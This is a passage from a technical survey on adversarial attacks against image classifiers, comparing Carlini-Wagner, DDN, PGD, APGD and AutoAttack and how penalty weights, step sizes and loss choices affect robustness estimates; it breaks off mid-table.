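Scaling the logits by 10 multiplies the numerator by 10 and the denominator by 100, so the ratio falls by a factor of 10. If pixels run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every coefficient shrinks by a factor of 255, and the critical weight in the example rises from 0.16 to about 10,400.

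Defensive distillation at a temperature of 100 made logits about 80 times larger, which on its own would lower the critical weight by the same factor. Rony and colleagues avoided this problem in 2020 by dividing the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 then give 0.5, and so do logits of 20, 10 and 0.

That division doesn't remove the differences between images. Under the same linear classifier, an image with twice the margin needs twice the weight, and in a deep network the gradient also varies from image to image. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) plots the best weight that the Carlini-Wagner search found for each of a set of digit images. The weights ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, a factor of 65,536.

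They also found that models trained on adversarial examples often needed higher weights. The linear formula may explain this, because a defence that halves the coefficients without changing the margin doubles the distance to the boundary but quadruples the critical weight. A weight tuned on an undefended model can therefore be too low for a defended one.

### Too small or too large

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner tested the logit hinge on digits with weights from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded with weights below 0.1, and the distances it found were larger once the weight rose above about 1.

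The linear example shows how both ends cause trouble even when the problem is convex. Take plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.01, starting from the original image and ignoring the box:

| Weight $c$ | Steps until the attack first succeeds | Distance at that step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | never | – |
| 0.17 | 141 | 0.400 |
| 0.2 | 80 | 0.401 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.416 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.0 |

At the critical weight of 0.16, the image keeps getting closer to the boundary but never reaches it. Just above that weight, it slowly arrives almost exactly at the nearest point. At a weight of 20, it overshoots on the first step. The distance term then pulls it back by only 2% per step, so it needs another 45 steps to get close to 0.4.

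The overshoot depends on the weight multiplied by the step size, so a smaller step would reduce it. Adam also reduces it by rescaling each gradient. But neither corrects the direction of the first steps, which doesn't account for the distance when the weight is large. On a curved boundary, that can lead to a poor local minimum.

Carlini and Wagner choose the smallest weight at which the attack succeeds. In their tests, this gave a distance within 5% of the best result 70% of the time and within 30% of it 98% of the time. The best result is the smallest distance the attack reached at any weight, which may still be above the true minimum.

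Surrogates built on probabilities are nearly flat at the original image but steep near the boundary, so no constant weight suits the whole run. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. If the objective uses plain L2 distance, which rises by 1 for each unit moved, the image moves only when $c$ times the surrogate's gradient exceeds 1, so the starting weight must exceed $2^{20}$, or about a million. Near the boundary, a weight just above 2 is enough, and a weight of a million makes the weighted surrogate's gradient about 500,000 times as large as the distance term's. With squared distance, the image can always move a little, but at a weight of 1 it would stop after moving about 0.0000005.

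### What the search costs

The Carlini-Wagner search spends much of its time on weights that prove useless. Suppose an image has a critical weight of 30 and the search starts at 0.01, as it did in the 2018 experiments by Rony and colleagues. If every run converges, the search tries nine weights: 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10, 100, 55, 32.5, 21.25 and about 26.9. Six of the nine runs produce no adversarial example, and each run can take 10,000 steps.

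Rony and colleagues compared this search with their own attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), which has no penalty weight and lengthens or shortens the change after each step. They ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 images from each of three datasets, using one graphics card. In the table, "9 × 10,000" means nine weights with up to 10,000 steps each, and the mean distance includes only successful attacks.

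| Images | Attack and steps | Success | Mean L2 | Gradients per image | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 10,000 | 100% | 1.396 | 54,007 | 857 s |
| | Carlini-Wagner, 1 × 100 | 99.4% | 1.592 | 100 | 1.7 s |
| | Carlini-Wagner, 4 × 25 | 100% | 1.738 | 100 | 1.7 s |
| | DDN, 100 | 100% | 1.456 | 100 | 1.5 s |
| | DDN, 1,000 | 100% | 1.424 | 1,000 | 15 s |
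| Small colour images (CIFAR-10) | Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 10,000 | 100% | 0.154 | 36,009 | 1,793 s |
| | Carlini-Wagner, 1 × 100 | 99.8% | 0.173 | 91 | 4.6 s |
| | Carlini-Wagner, 4 × 25 | 100% | 0.192 | 60 | 3.0 s |
| | DDN, 100 | 100% | 0.150 | 100 | 4.7 s |
| | DDN, 1,000 | 100% | 0.148 | 1,000 | 48 s |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 10,000 | 100% | 0.469 | 21,309 | 127,756 s |
| | Carlini-Wagner, 1 × 100 | 100% | 0.986 | 48 | 287 s |
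| | Carlini-Wagner, 4 × 25 | 100% | 1.581 | 63 | 379 s |
| | DDN, 100 | 99.6% | 0.383 | 100 | 594 s |
| | DDN, 1,000 | 100% | 0.362 | 1,000 | 5,934 s |

On photographs, the full search took over 35 hours, while DDN took ten minutes and found adversarial examples that were 18% closer to the original images on average. DDN's mean leaves out the 0.4% of images on which it failed, but that doesn't explain the gap, because its median, which counts failures as very large distances, was also lower (0.323, compared with 0.398 for the full search). On digits, the full search found distances 4% shorter than those of the 100-step DDN run, but used more than 500 times the computing time.

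In the short Carlini-Wagner runs, 100 steps were too few to search properly, because splitting them among four weights left only 25 for each. Compared with using all 100 steps on a single weight, the split raised the success rate slightly on digits and colour images, but it increased the mean distance by 9% on digits, 11% on colour images and 60% on photographs.

Even these short runs relied on a search that the table doesn't include. Rony and colleagues first tried 35 combinations of learning rate and starting weight on each dataset and kept the best. For the single-weight runs, they chose a starting weight of 1 for digits, 0.1 for colour images and 1 for photographs. DDN used the same settings on every dataset.

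Using one penalty weight for a whole dataset works worst on difficult targets. When Rony and colleagues targeted the hardest wrong class for each digit image, the single-weight attack succeeded on 31.7% of images and the four-weight version on 69.9%. DDN succeeded on all of them with the same budget of 100 steps.

How much this computation matters depends on the purpose. Carlini and Wagner argued in 2016 that their attacks were fast enough for a real attacker, since none took more than a few minutes on one input. But evaluating a defence means attacking thousands of images. Training a model on adversarial examples requires new ones at every step, which rules out a search that computes tens of thousands of gradients per image.

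### When a poor search looks like robustness

A failed attack is easy to mistake for a strong defence. In their 2020 experiments, Rony and colleagues attacked a digit classifier trained with interval bounds, a method that computes a guaranteed range for each neuron's output and trains the network to answer correctly across that range. The Carlini-Wagner attack fooled it on 2.61% of images with 1,000 steps for each of nine weights, and on 2.63% with 10,000 steps for each.

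A robustness curve drawn from those results would stay near 97% however much the attacker was allowed to change the image. With 1,000 steps, DDN fooled the same network on 99.27% of images and needed an L2 distance of no more than 0.97 for half of them.

The error is harder to notice when an attack succeeds on every image. In 2018, Rony and colleagues tested a digit classifier that Madry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples. The long Carlini-Wagner search succeeded on every image, at a mean distance of 2.08. DDN succeeded on 99.6% of images, at a mean distance of 1.84. The mean fell to 1.69 when they took the closest example that Carlini-Wagner, DDN or DeepFool had found for each image.

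On an undefended digit classifier, the mean distance was 1.40 with Carlini-Wagner and 1.38 with the combined results, so Carlini-Wagner's error was much larger on the defended model. The defence increased the mean distance by 49% when measured with Carlini-Wagner alone, but by only 23% when measured with the combined results.

### How far from the true minimum?

Comparing attacks with each other can't show how much they all miss. The 2017 comparison with exact minima, in which Carlini and colleagues found an average L-infinity gap of about 12% on a small digit classifier, included a second network with the same architecture, trained on adversarial examples:

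| Distance | Cases the verifier finished | Mean attack distance | Mean exact minimum | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Here adversarial training did not make the attack less accurate under L-infinity. On the 35 cases that the verifier finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the attack's mean distance from 0.042 to 0.18 and the exact minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, both increases by a factor of a little over four.

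The gaps clustered on particular images, so an average over many images hides how large they could be. If the attack did badly toward one wrong label, it often did badly toward others. For one image of a 9 on the defended network, the exact minima were 21% to 47% below the attack's distances.

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, made a larger comparison under L-infinity, with about 2,250 images from each of the digit and small-colour-image datasets. They ran six attacks, including Carlini-Wagner, plus random noise, and kept the closest adversarial example for each image. The networks had about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, small enough for Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer solver to find the exact minimum for most images.

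On average, the combined attacks overestimated the minimum distance by 4.1% on digits and 2.2% on colour images. Faster settings, which took about eight hours on a desktop computer, gave similar overestimates of 4.7% and 2.0%. More computation on the same attacks therefore gained little. The averages leave out 12% of the digit cases and 16% of the colour-image cases, for which the solver didn't establish the exact minimum.

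### How much of the harm comes from the weight?

A penalty attack can give a poor result for reasons other than a badly chosen weight. On the interval-trained digit classifier, the weight probably wasn't the cause. The usual search raises the weight from 0.001 to 100,000 after eight failures in a row, so it probably didn't stop at weights that were too small. Running ten times as many steps also made almost no difference. A more likely cause is a gradient that is close to zero or points the wrong way, which no weight can fix.

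Carlini and colleagues traced the gaps they measured to local minima. The penalty weight does not explain these gaps. DeepFool, which has no penalty weight, did much worse than Carlini-Wagner on the Madry classifier, with a mean distance of 4.96 and 91.6% success.

The number of steps run at each weight can also matter. On another adversarially trained digit classifier in the 2020 tests, raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 for each of the nine weights cut the Carlini-Wagner attack's median distance from 3.32 to 2.28. The search over weights was the same, but the 1,000-step runs had been too short.

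Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, gave every attack the same limit of 2,000 queries per image, counting each forward or backward pass through the model as one query. That allows about 1,000 gradient steps in total, so nine weights would get about 110 steps each. The score compares how far an attack lowers the model's robustness curve, across all budgets, with how far the best results from all the attacks lower it. A score of 100 means that no other attack found a closer adversarial example for any image. Five software libraries supplied versions of the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, and their scores on CIFAR-10 varied widely:

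| Model | Best Carlini-Wagner version | Worst Carlini-Wagner version | Best DDN version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.0 | 65.3 | 98.0 |
| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 95.2 | 44.8 | 98.0 |
| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 95.5 | 68.8 | 96.6 |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 79.0 | 58.0 | 83.2 |
| Certified defence | 60.3 | 44.0 | 88.7 |

Some of the extra computation that the penalty method appears to need comes from poor implementation. For example, one library computed the gradients of two logits separately, using two backward passes where one would do. But even the best version did much worse than DDN on the certified model, though it nearly matched DDN on the undefended model with the same query limit. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) still uses this benchmark to select attacks that come close to the smallest possible change.

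The benchmark also makes it hard to attribute DDN's advantage solely to its lack of a penalty weight. DDN scales every gradient to the same length and shrinks its steps over time. Nearly all the top-ranked attacks normalize or project their gradients, and Cinà and colleagues found that none of the first-place attacks used a fixed step size. Normalizing prevents a tiny gradient from stalling the attack, with or without a penalty. None of these comparisons changes only the weight, so they don't show how much of the difference it causes. The clearest evidence against the weight itself is still Carlini and Wagner's test, which varied $c$ while keeping the surrogate the same.

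The weight search often does well if given enough time. On targeted attacks against small colour images in 2018, the full Carlini-Wagner search reached a mean distance of 0.280, slightly better than the 0.287 that DDN reached in 1,000 steps. In the 2020 tests on three CIFAR-10 models, the Carlini-Wagner search had a typical median distance of 0.40, compared with 0.38 for the best attack. The result was the same with 1,000 steps per weight as with 10,000, so most of the default computation was unnecessary on those models.

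A penalty also works with distances for which nobody has designed a special attack. In 2020, Rony and colleagues replaced L2 in the Carlini-Wagner objective with LPIPS, a measure of perceptual similarity based on a neural network's internal features. On CIFAR-10, the modified attack reached a median distance of 0.0047, compared with 0.0060 for their own new method, which adjusts the weight as it runs. On photographs, the new method did better, with a median of 0.0113 compared with 0.0207 for the modified Carlini-Wagner attack. In both cases, the modified attack used several times as many passes through the model.

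## What changes when the distance becomes the constraint?

In the penalized problem, the distance and the surrogate loss share one objective, and the weight between them has to suit each image. The fixed-budget problem removes the weight by taking the distance out of the objective. The attacker chooses a budget $\varepsilon$ and looks for the change within that budget that raises the loss most:

$$\text{maximize } L(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^m.$$

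Here $L$ is a surrogate that the attacker wants to raise, such as the cross-entropy for the true label or the margin with its sign reversed. It is the only term in the objective, so there is no balance to tune. The remaining constraints, a ball and a box, are easy to project onto, unlike the set of misclassified images. Rony and colleagues gave this in 2018 as the reason that the worst change in a fixed region is easier to find than the nearest adversarial example.

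### An old constraint

The fixed-budget problem is as old as the penalized one. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), studied classifiers such as detectors of malicious PDF files, which flag a file when a score $g(x)$ is zero or more. Starting from a malicious file $x^0$, their attacker solves

$$\text{minimize } g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}.$$

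Biggio and colleagues rejected attacks that stop just across the decision boundary, because a defender could block them by shifting the detection threshold slightly. They wanted confident errors, and an attacker who seeks confidence needs a limit, $d_{\max}$, on how much to change the input. This limit represented the attacker's effort. In spam filtering, for example, a spammer can change only so many words before the message loses its meaning. Biggio and colleagues raised $d_{\max}$ in stages to see how well each classifier resisted the attack, which amounts to drawing a robustness curve.

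Their algorithm takes a step of fixed length against the gradient and projects the result back whenever it lies more than $d_{\max}$ from the starting point. It can also include a weighted term, but to reward resemblance to known legitimate files. Without this term, gradient descent could end in a flat region far from any training data, where the score is unreliable. *Wild Patterns* (2017) describes how to extend this attack from two classes to many, in both targeted and untargeted forms.

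### The sign step

For deep networks, the fixed budget became popular because it allowed a very cheap attack. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the loss with its linear approximation at the original image. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss there,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g \cdot \delta.$$

Under an L-infinity budget, each pixel can change by at most $\varepsilon$ in either direction, independently of the others. The term $g_i \delta_i$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon |g_i|$, and it reaches that value when $\delta_i$ is $\varepsilon$ times the sign of $g_i$. The best change for the whole image is

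$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\text{sign}(g),$$

and it raises the linear approximation by $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, the budget times the dual norm of the gradient. This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient and no search.

The same argument works for the other norms. For the linear classifier with margin $2 - (3a + 4b)$, it gives the directions in the worked example, and the steps are exact. With an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the sign step lowers the margin by 2.1 and the attack succeeds, as it does for any budget of at least 2/7. The method is also exact for logistic regression. On a logistic regression model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error from 1.6% to 99% with a budget of 0.25. With the same budget, a nonlinear digit network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

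On nonlinear networks, a single step is only as good as the linear approximation behind it, and Carlini and Wagner point out that its designers wanted speed rather than the closest possible examples. The obvious improvement is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. At each step, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, moved every pixel by one brightness level out of 255 and then clipped the result to within $\varepsilon$ of the original. When $\varepsilon$ is 16 levels, their rule sets the number of steps at 20.

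The two attacks were compared on 50,000 photographs. The iterated attack found better adversarial images at budgets below 48 levels. Above that it stopped improving, while the single large step continued to lower the network's accuracy, almost to zero at a budget of 128. A change that large destroys the content of the photographs, so the result has little practical importance. But both attacks search the same set of images, so the iterated attack was failing to find errors that existed in that set.

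### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, recognised the iterated attack as projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for constrained problems, and started it from random points in the ball. With an L-infinity budget, it works as follows:

```
repeat for each restart:
    δ ← a random change, each entry between −ε and ε
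    δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
    repeat T times:
        g ← gradient of L at x + δ
        δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
        δ ← clip(δ, −ε, ε)
        δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
        if the classifier is wrong at x + δ:  return x + δ
return "nothing found"
```

The early exit is enough for an attacker who only needs an error, but one who wants a confident error runs all $T$ steps and keeps the image with the highest loss. For an L2 budget, the step becomes $\alpha\, g/\|g\|_2$, and the first clip becomes a projection that scales $\delta$ down to length $\varepsilon$ if it is longer.

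Neither kind of step depends on the length of the gradient, so multiplying the loss by a positive constant doesn't change them. In the penalized problem, it would have the same effect as changing $c$. The attacker still has to choose the step size $\alpha$, the number of steps and the number of restarts. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on digits with a budget of 0.3. On small colour images (CIFAR-10), they used 7 steps of 2 brightness levels with a budget of 8.

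Standard PGD works only with distances that have a projection formula, while a penalty attack doesn't need one. Liang and colleagues note that most distances other than the usual norms have no such formula.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The fixed budget also gave researchers a way to state what a robust network should achieve. Mądry and colleagues train the parameters $\theta$ to solve

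$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the images it produces. If the worst-case cross-entropy at an image is below $\log 2$, the true class has a probability above one half everywhere in the ball, so no allowed change can make the network misclassify that image. A full penalty search is too slow for this loop and would return images at a different distance for each input, while PGD stays within the distance limit and takes a fixed number of steps.

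How well the inner problem is solved matters a great deal. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on single sign steps with large budgets had no resistance to PGD. Accuracy against a sign step can also be misleading. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023), a CIFAR-10 network trained on sign steps ended training with 75% accuracy on ordinary images and 94% on images altered by a sign step, but 1.5% against ten steps of PGD.

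Updating $\theta$ requires the gradient of the inner maximum. Danskin's theorem lets us compute it by finding the worst change, holding it fixed, and taking the gradient of the ordinary loss at that point. The theorem assumes a continuously differentiable loss and an exact maximizer. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that ReLU networks violate the first assumption and PGD the second. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also notes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but that training this way works well in practice against the kind of change used in training.

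Even with exact maximizers, training on one worst change may not reduce the worst-case loss. Suppose two changes tie for the worst loss, and near the current parameters $(u, v) = (0, 0)$ their losses are $1 + u + v$ and $1 - 2u + v$. A step of 0.1 against the gradient of the first loss moves the parameters to $(-0.1, -0.1)$. The first loss falls to 0.8, but the second rises to 1.1, so the worst case is higher than before. Lowering $v$ alone would have reduced both losses. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes this failure and a remedy from 2023, Danskin's Descent Direction, which combines the gradients from several adversarial examples. Here, weighting the first gradient by two thirds and the second by one third cancels the $u$ terms, so the step lowers only $v$.

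### Why the swap preserves the answer

The fixed-budget problem returns the worst image within a given distance, which is not what the original problem asked for. The two are nevertheless tied together exactly. Let $D$ be the minimum distance, and let $M(\varepsilon)$ be the smallest margin that any image in the box can have within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. Then

$$D \le \varepsilon \quad \text{exactly when} \quad M(\varepsilon) \le 0.$$

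Suppose $D \le \varepsilon$. Then the nearest adversarial example lies within the budget and has a margin of zero or less, so $M(\varepsilon)$, the smallest margin within the budget, is also zero or less. Conversely, suppose $M(\varepsilon) \le 0$. The image that attains this margin fools the classifier and is at most $\varepsilon$ from the original, so $D \le \varepsilon$.

The proof assumes only that the margin is continuous, so that a smallest value exists, and that ties count as successes. It doesn't require convexity, a Lagrange multiplier or a margin that crosses zero with nonzero slope.

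Constraining the distance gives the right answer in two examples where the penalty method failed. In the first, the margin falls to zero at distance 1 and drops sharply beyond distance 2, and no weight on the signed margin gives the right answer. $M(\varepsilon)$ still reaches zero at exactly $\varepsilon = 1$, because the budget excludes the drop beyond distance 2. In the second, the margin is $(1-d)^2$ up to the boundary, and the hinge fails at every finite weight. With the constraint, $M(\varepsilon) = (1-\varepsilon)^2$, which also reaches zero at 1.

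A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so $M$ never increases with $\varepsilon$. If an attack that solves the inner problem succeeds at some budget, it succeeds at every larger one, and if it fails, it fails at every smaller one. Bisection can therefore locate $D$. The search starts with a budget of 0, which fails, and a budget known to succeed. At each step it runs the attack at the midpoint and keeps the half of the interval that still has a failure at one end and a success at the other, which halves the interval containing $D$. In the linear example with L2 distance, $M(\varepsilon) = 2 - 5\varepsilon$. Starting from the interval between 0 and 1, the search tries 0.5 (success), 0.25 (failure), 0.375 (failure) and 0.4375 (success), and seven runs place $D$ within an interval narrower than 0.01.

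The Carlini-Wagner search also bisects, but over $c$, and narrowing an interval of weights doesn't necessarily narrow the range of distances. In the example with the sharp drop, the minimizer jumps past the true distance of 1 at a single weight, so narrowing the interval around that weight never brings the search closer to the true distance. Rescaling the logits changes the right weight but doesn't change the sign of $M$ at any budget. With the hinge on a ReLU network, a perfect optimizer would make the search over $c$ sound too, so the budget's advantage in that case is practical. The budget is in the same units as the answer, and the distance of any adversarial example found is an upper limit for the rest of the search.

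### Searching over budgets in practice

Rony and colleagues ran both searches in 2020. Inside the bisection, they used a targeted version of APGD, an automatic form of PGD, and searched to a precision of 0.01 in L2 distance. The medians below are geometric means over three networks for CIFAR-10, three for photographs and four for digits. Each attack used about as many backward passes as forward passes.

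| Images | Attack | Success | Median L2 | Forward passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | APGD with bisection | 100% | 0.38 | 5,345 |
| | Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 10,000 | 100% | 0.40 | 78,081 |
| | Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 1,000 | 100% | 0.40 | 7,976 |
| Photographs | APGD with bisection | 100% | 0.34 | 6,096 |
| | Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 10,000 | 99.8% | 0.57 | 67,479 |
| | Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 1,000 | 99.8% | 0.57 | 7,248 |
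| Digits | APGD with bisection | 99.98% | 2.52 | 12,271 |
| | Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 10,000 | 40.2% | – | 85,907 |

On CIFAR-10, bisection over budgets found slightly closer adversarial examples than the long Carlini-Wagner run, using about a fifteenth of the forward passes. That ratio overstates the savings, because most of the long run's steps were unnecessary. Bisection needed only a third fewer passes than the shorter Carlini-Wagner run. On photographs, bisection's advantage in distance was much larger, and running Carlini-Wagner for more steps did not reduce it.

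The digit results show that bisection can overestimate the minimum distance. It reached a median of 2.52, while Rony and colleagues' 2018 attack, DDN, reached 1.61 with 1,000 passes. On two of the four digit networks, bisection was slightly better than the best of the other attacks. The high figure comes from the other two, both of which had L-infinity defences. Bisection's guarantee holds only if the inner attack finds an error whenever one exists, and on those two networks it evidently did not.

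If PGD misses an adversarial example that exists within the budget, bisection can settle on too large a distance. Take the earlier one-pixel classifier, which errs if the pixel brightens by 0.2 or darkens by 0.3, and suppose PGD always starts by darkening. At a budget of 0.25, it stops at −0.25 and finds nothing, although brightening by 0.2 would have worked. Bisection then rules out every budget below 0.25 and settles on 0.3. This is the same local minimum that traps a penalty attack.

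### Local maxima and flat gradients

The problem is still hard after the swap. A neural network's loss is not concave in the input, so gradient steps can end in a local maximum. The reduction from 3-SAT applies unchanged, because it is already about whether any change of at most 0.5 per pixel fools the network. Flat gradients are as harmful as before. In the earlier example where the margin doesn't change near the original image, PGD moves only if a random start lands on the slope.

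Mądry and colleagues argued that local maxima do little harm in practice. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The maxima were far apart, in directions almost at right angles to one another, but their losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much better maxima, which would make PGD a universal test of robustness to such attacks.

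Their own results show some limits to this. On digits with a budget of 0.3, their network's accuracy was 93.2% against one run of 40 steps but 89.3% against 20 restarts of 100 steps, so the shorter attack missed errors on about 4% of the images. On CIFAR-10, going from 7 steps to 20 lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%. Clustered losses also can't show how far the cluster lies below the global maximum.

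### A higher loss need not be an error

The equivalence between $D$ and $M(\varepsilon)$ relies on the attack minimizing the margin. PGD usually maximizes cross-entropy instead. Robey and colleagues showed in 2023 that the classifier may correctly label the image with the highest cross-entropy in the ball even when it mislabels another image there.

Their worked case is a linear classifier with three classes. After a change of $a$ to the first input and $b$ to the second, the logits are

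$$\big(1 - b,\; -a,\; a\big),$$

and the first class is correct. The L2 budget is 0.8. Cross-entropy is highest at the change (0, 0.8), where the logits are (0.2, 0, 0). The classifier is still right. The change (0.57, 0.57) is also within the budget and gives logits of about (0.43, −0.57, 0.57), so the third class wins. But the cross-entropy there is 0.92, compared with 0.97 at the first point, and an attacker with a perfect optimizer would discard the adversarial example in favour of the failure.

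Cross-entropy depends on the combined strength of all the wrong classes. Lowering the true logit helps both wrong classes in this example, but an error occurs as soon as one of them overtakes the true class. The nearest error is at a distance of $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71. For every budget $\varepsilon$ below 1, however, cross-entropy is highest at $(0, \varepsilon)$, where the true class is still ahead. Even without local maxima or flat gradients, a bisection that checked only that image at each budget would therefore return a distance of 1, which is 41% too large.

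Robey and colleagues also give a more general example with $K$ classes. The classifier assigns one image nearly equal probabilities for all classes, with the true class slightly ahead. It assigns another image just under one half for the true class and just over one half for a single wrong class. With ten classes, true-class probabilities of 0.11 for the first image and 0.49 for the second give losses of 2.21 and 0.71, so the correctly classified image has about three times the loss of the misclassified one. They conclude that the loss can be arbitrarily large without an error, but this is possible only if the number of classes grows. For a fixed $K$, a loss above $\log K$ means that the true class has a probability below $1/K$, so some other class must be ahead. A loss below $\log 2$ means that the true class has a probability above one half, so the classification is correct. Only losses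 between these two values are ambiguous, a range of 0.69 to 2.30 for ten classes and 0.69 to 6.91 for a thousand. With two classes, the two values are equal, so the mismatch disappears.

BETA (Best Targeted Attack) fixes this by returning to the margin. It runs a separate optimization for each wrong class $j$, raising $Z_j - Z_y$ and projecting onto the ball and box after every step, then keeps the image with the largest $Z_j - Z_y$. If that value is positive, the image is an adversarial example. If every optimization reached its global maximum without a positive value, no adversarial example exists within the budget. This is the $M(\varepsilon)$ equivalence again, with the minimum over classes written out.

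In this formulation, the defender still trains on cross-entropy, which is an upper bound on the error, up to a constant factor, so lowering it pushes errors down. Raising an upper bound does not guarantee more errors, so the attacker optimizes a different function. The game is therefore no longer zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is no longer exactly the other's loss. The 2025 thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* repeats the argument and still describes the zero-sum form as ubiquitous.

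It is less clear how much the mismatch matters in practice. On CIFAR-10, the best checkpoints of networks trained with ten-step BETA and ten-step PGD had 44.3% and 44.4% accuracy under APGD, respectively. The new formulation did prevent a late decline, since the BETA network was still at 44.1% by the end of training, while the PGD network had dropped to 42.6%. BETA training takes considerably longer because the attack targets each wrong class.

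### Step sizes that adjust themselves

The fixed-budget problem has no penalty weight, but PGD has a step size, and a bad one can also make a weak network look strong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step size the loss levels off after a few iterations, except with extremely small steps, which don't give better results. An evaluation with 1,000 iterations may therefore be barely stronger than one with 50.

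Their version, Auto-PGD or APGD, asks the user only for the number of iterations. It starts with a step of $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the ball, and adds momentum, so that each move is 75% the new step and 25% the previous move. At set checkpoints it decides whether to halve the step size. With 100 iterations, these come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step if either

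- fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or
- the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss hasn't improved since.

After halving the step size, the attack resumes from the best image found so far. It explores the ball with large steps during the long first stretch, then refines the best candidate during the later, shorter ones. A run with more iterations explores for longer, so its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher.

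Croce and Hein tested this on 43 networks with L-infinity defences. They compared APGD with the best of six PGD variants, chosen separately for each network, and APGD did better on 32 of the 43 with cross-entropy and on 37 with the logit margin. The average gain was modest, though. These are the mean accuracies that the attacks left, where lower is better for the attacker:

| Loss | Best single PGD setting | APGD |
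|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Logit margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| Difference-of-logits ratio | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss from cross-entropy to the margin lowers accuracy by more than four points in both columns, while changing the step-size rule lowers it by one or two points.

### The scale of the logits again

Besides the mismatch, cross-entropy has another weakness. If the network is almost certain of the right answer, the gradient can round to exactly zero, as it did under defensive distillation, and then even the sign step leaves the input unchanged.

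Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD achieved very little. After they divided the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted labels, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.

The margin avoids the rounding problem in most cases, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits, and an extreme scale could in principle hide its gradient too. Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), from which Rony and colleagues took their rescaled margin. With $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(3)}$ as the largest and third-largest logits, it is

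$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{Z_y - \max_{i \ne y} Z_i}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}}.$$

The denominator is positive unless the top three logits tie, so the ratio has the opposite sign to the margin. A budget therefore contains a strict error exactly when the highest DLR in it is positive, which means the rescaling preserves the link to the minimum distance.

A targeted version of DLR replaces the runner-up with a chosen class $t$. With the original denominator, the ratio would always be −1 when the true class was the largest and $t$ the third-largest, so Croce and Hein change the denominator to subtract the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits. On their networks with L-infinity defences, the plain margin was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. On networks with L2 defences, the choice of loss made little difference.

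### AutoAttack

No single attack did well on every network, so Croce and Hein combined four of them, with fixed settings, into AutoAttack:

- APGD on cross-entropy, untargeted, with one run of 100 iterations
- APGD on the targeted DLR loss, against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes
- their own boundary attack, FAB, also against nine classes, which looks for the nearest error and ignores the budget while it searches
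- Square Attack, a random search with 5,000 queries that uses no gradients

AutoAttack, the standard fixed-budget test, runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. The third solves the minimum-distortion problem, searching for the smallest change that fools the network. The fourth is included for networks whose gradients are useless to an attacker.

In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks with published defences and compared the results with the accuracies in the original papers. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy for all but one network, where the difference was 0.03 points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8. The table shows the accuracies, in percent under an L-infinity attack, of two networks by Mądry and colleagues and four of those with the largest drops.

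| Network | Originally reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
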